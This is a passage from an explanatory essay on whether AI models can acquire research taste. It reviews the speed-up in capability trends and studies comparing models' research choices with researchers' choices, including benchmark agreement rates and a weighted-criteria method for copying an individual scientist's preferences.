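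Between 2023 and December 2025, the leading models' score on this measure doubled about every 14 months, which multiplies it by 1.8 each year. Since then it has doubled about every 3.0 months, which would multiply it by 16 in a year. The margin of error on that doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the yearly increase could be anywhere from about 5-fold to more than 100-fold. The trend doesn't show whether the newer models improved by learning from published research, from their own experiments or from some other kind of training. The measure also covers only how to solve a given problem, which is the part of taste that gets fast and clear feedback.

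Better choices can also save an AI agent from running experiments that fail. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that could write more candidate solutions than it could run. They added a language model to pick the most promising ones, without training it on outcomes. The agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when the added model relied on reasoning alone, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments.

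Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares the company's models with its own researchers, using 129 real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. At that point in each session, the models proposed a next step, and a judge compared it with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and the later Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

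The improvement between models is informative, but winning 64 per cent of the comparisons doesn't show that the model has better taste than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had turned out badly. A colleague with the same taste would probably have won more than half of the comparisons too, since some of those choices turned out badly through bad luck. To correct for this, we would need to know how often another researcher's proposed step would have won at the same 129 moments.

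### Copying the judgement of particular people

An AI can also learn from particular scientists' preferences, without waiting for outcomes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models agree with researchers about AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers rated AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other. Other researchers agreed with that preference about 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the rest did no better than chance.

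The human figure depends heavily on which pairs Baig and colleagues kept. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other on only 53 per cent of comparisons, so most of the raw ratings contained very little a model could have learned. The figure for Fable 5 may also be partly luck. If all 19 models tested had guessed at random, the best would have reached about 60 per cent roughly half the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it put more effort into each pair, which we wouldn't expect from guessing.

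Examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped some models but not others. The models often learned simple rules from these examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such rules may be a poor way to judge research, but they could be enough for a system that only has to copy one researcher's preferences.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to do this with just 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers in quantum computing. Their system first scores every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty, generality and depth. The scores are the same for everyone, but the weights differ. For two proposals whose scores differ by *x*₁ on the first criterion, *x*₂ on the second, and so on, the system calculates

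*U* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆*x*₆ + adjustments for special cases,

and predicts that the researcher will prefer the first proposal if *U* is positive.

For example, suppose one proposal scores two points higher than another on novelty and one point lower on generality. A researcher who weights both criteria at 1 gets *U* = 2 − 1 = 1 and prefers the first proposal. A colleague who weights novelty at 0.3 and generality at 1 gets *U* = 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and prefers the second.

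Fifteen comparisons are very few for estimating six weights, so the system starts with weights fitted to the preferences of researchers in general and changes them only as far as the individual's answers suggest. Fan and colleagues report that it captured sharply different tastes, including cases in which two researchers preferred different items from the same pair.

An AI could therefore learn some of a scientist's taste from far fewer examples than she needed to develop it, much as a student learns from a mentor's judgments. It would also copy her mistakes. When two researchers disagree about the same pair of projects, AIs that copy them accurately will disagree too, and the 15 comparisons contain no evidence about which project would have worked.
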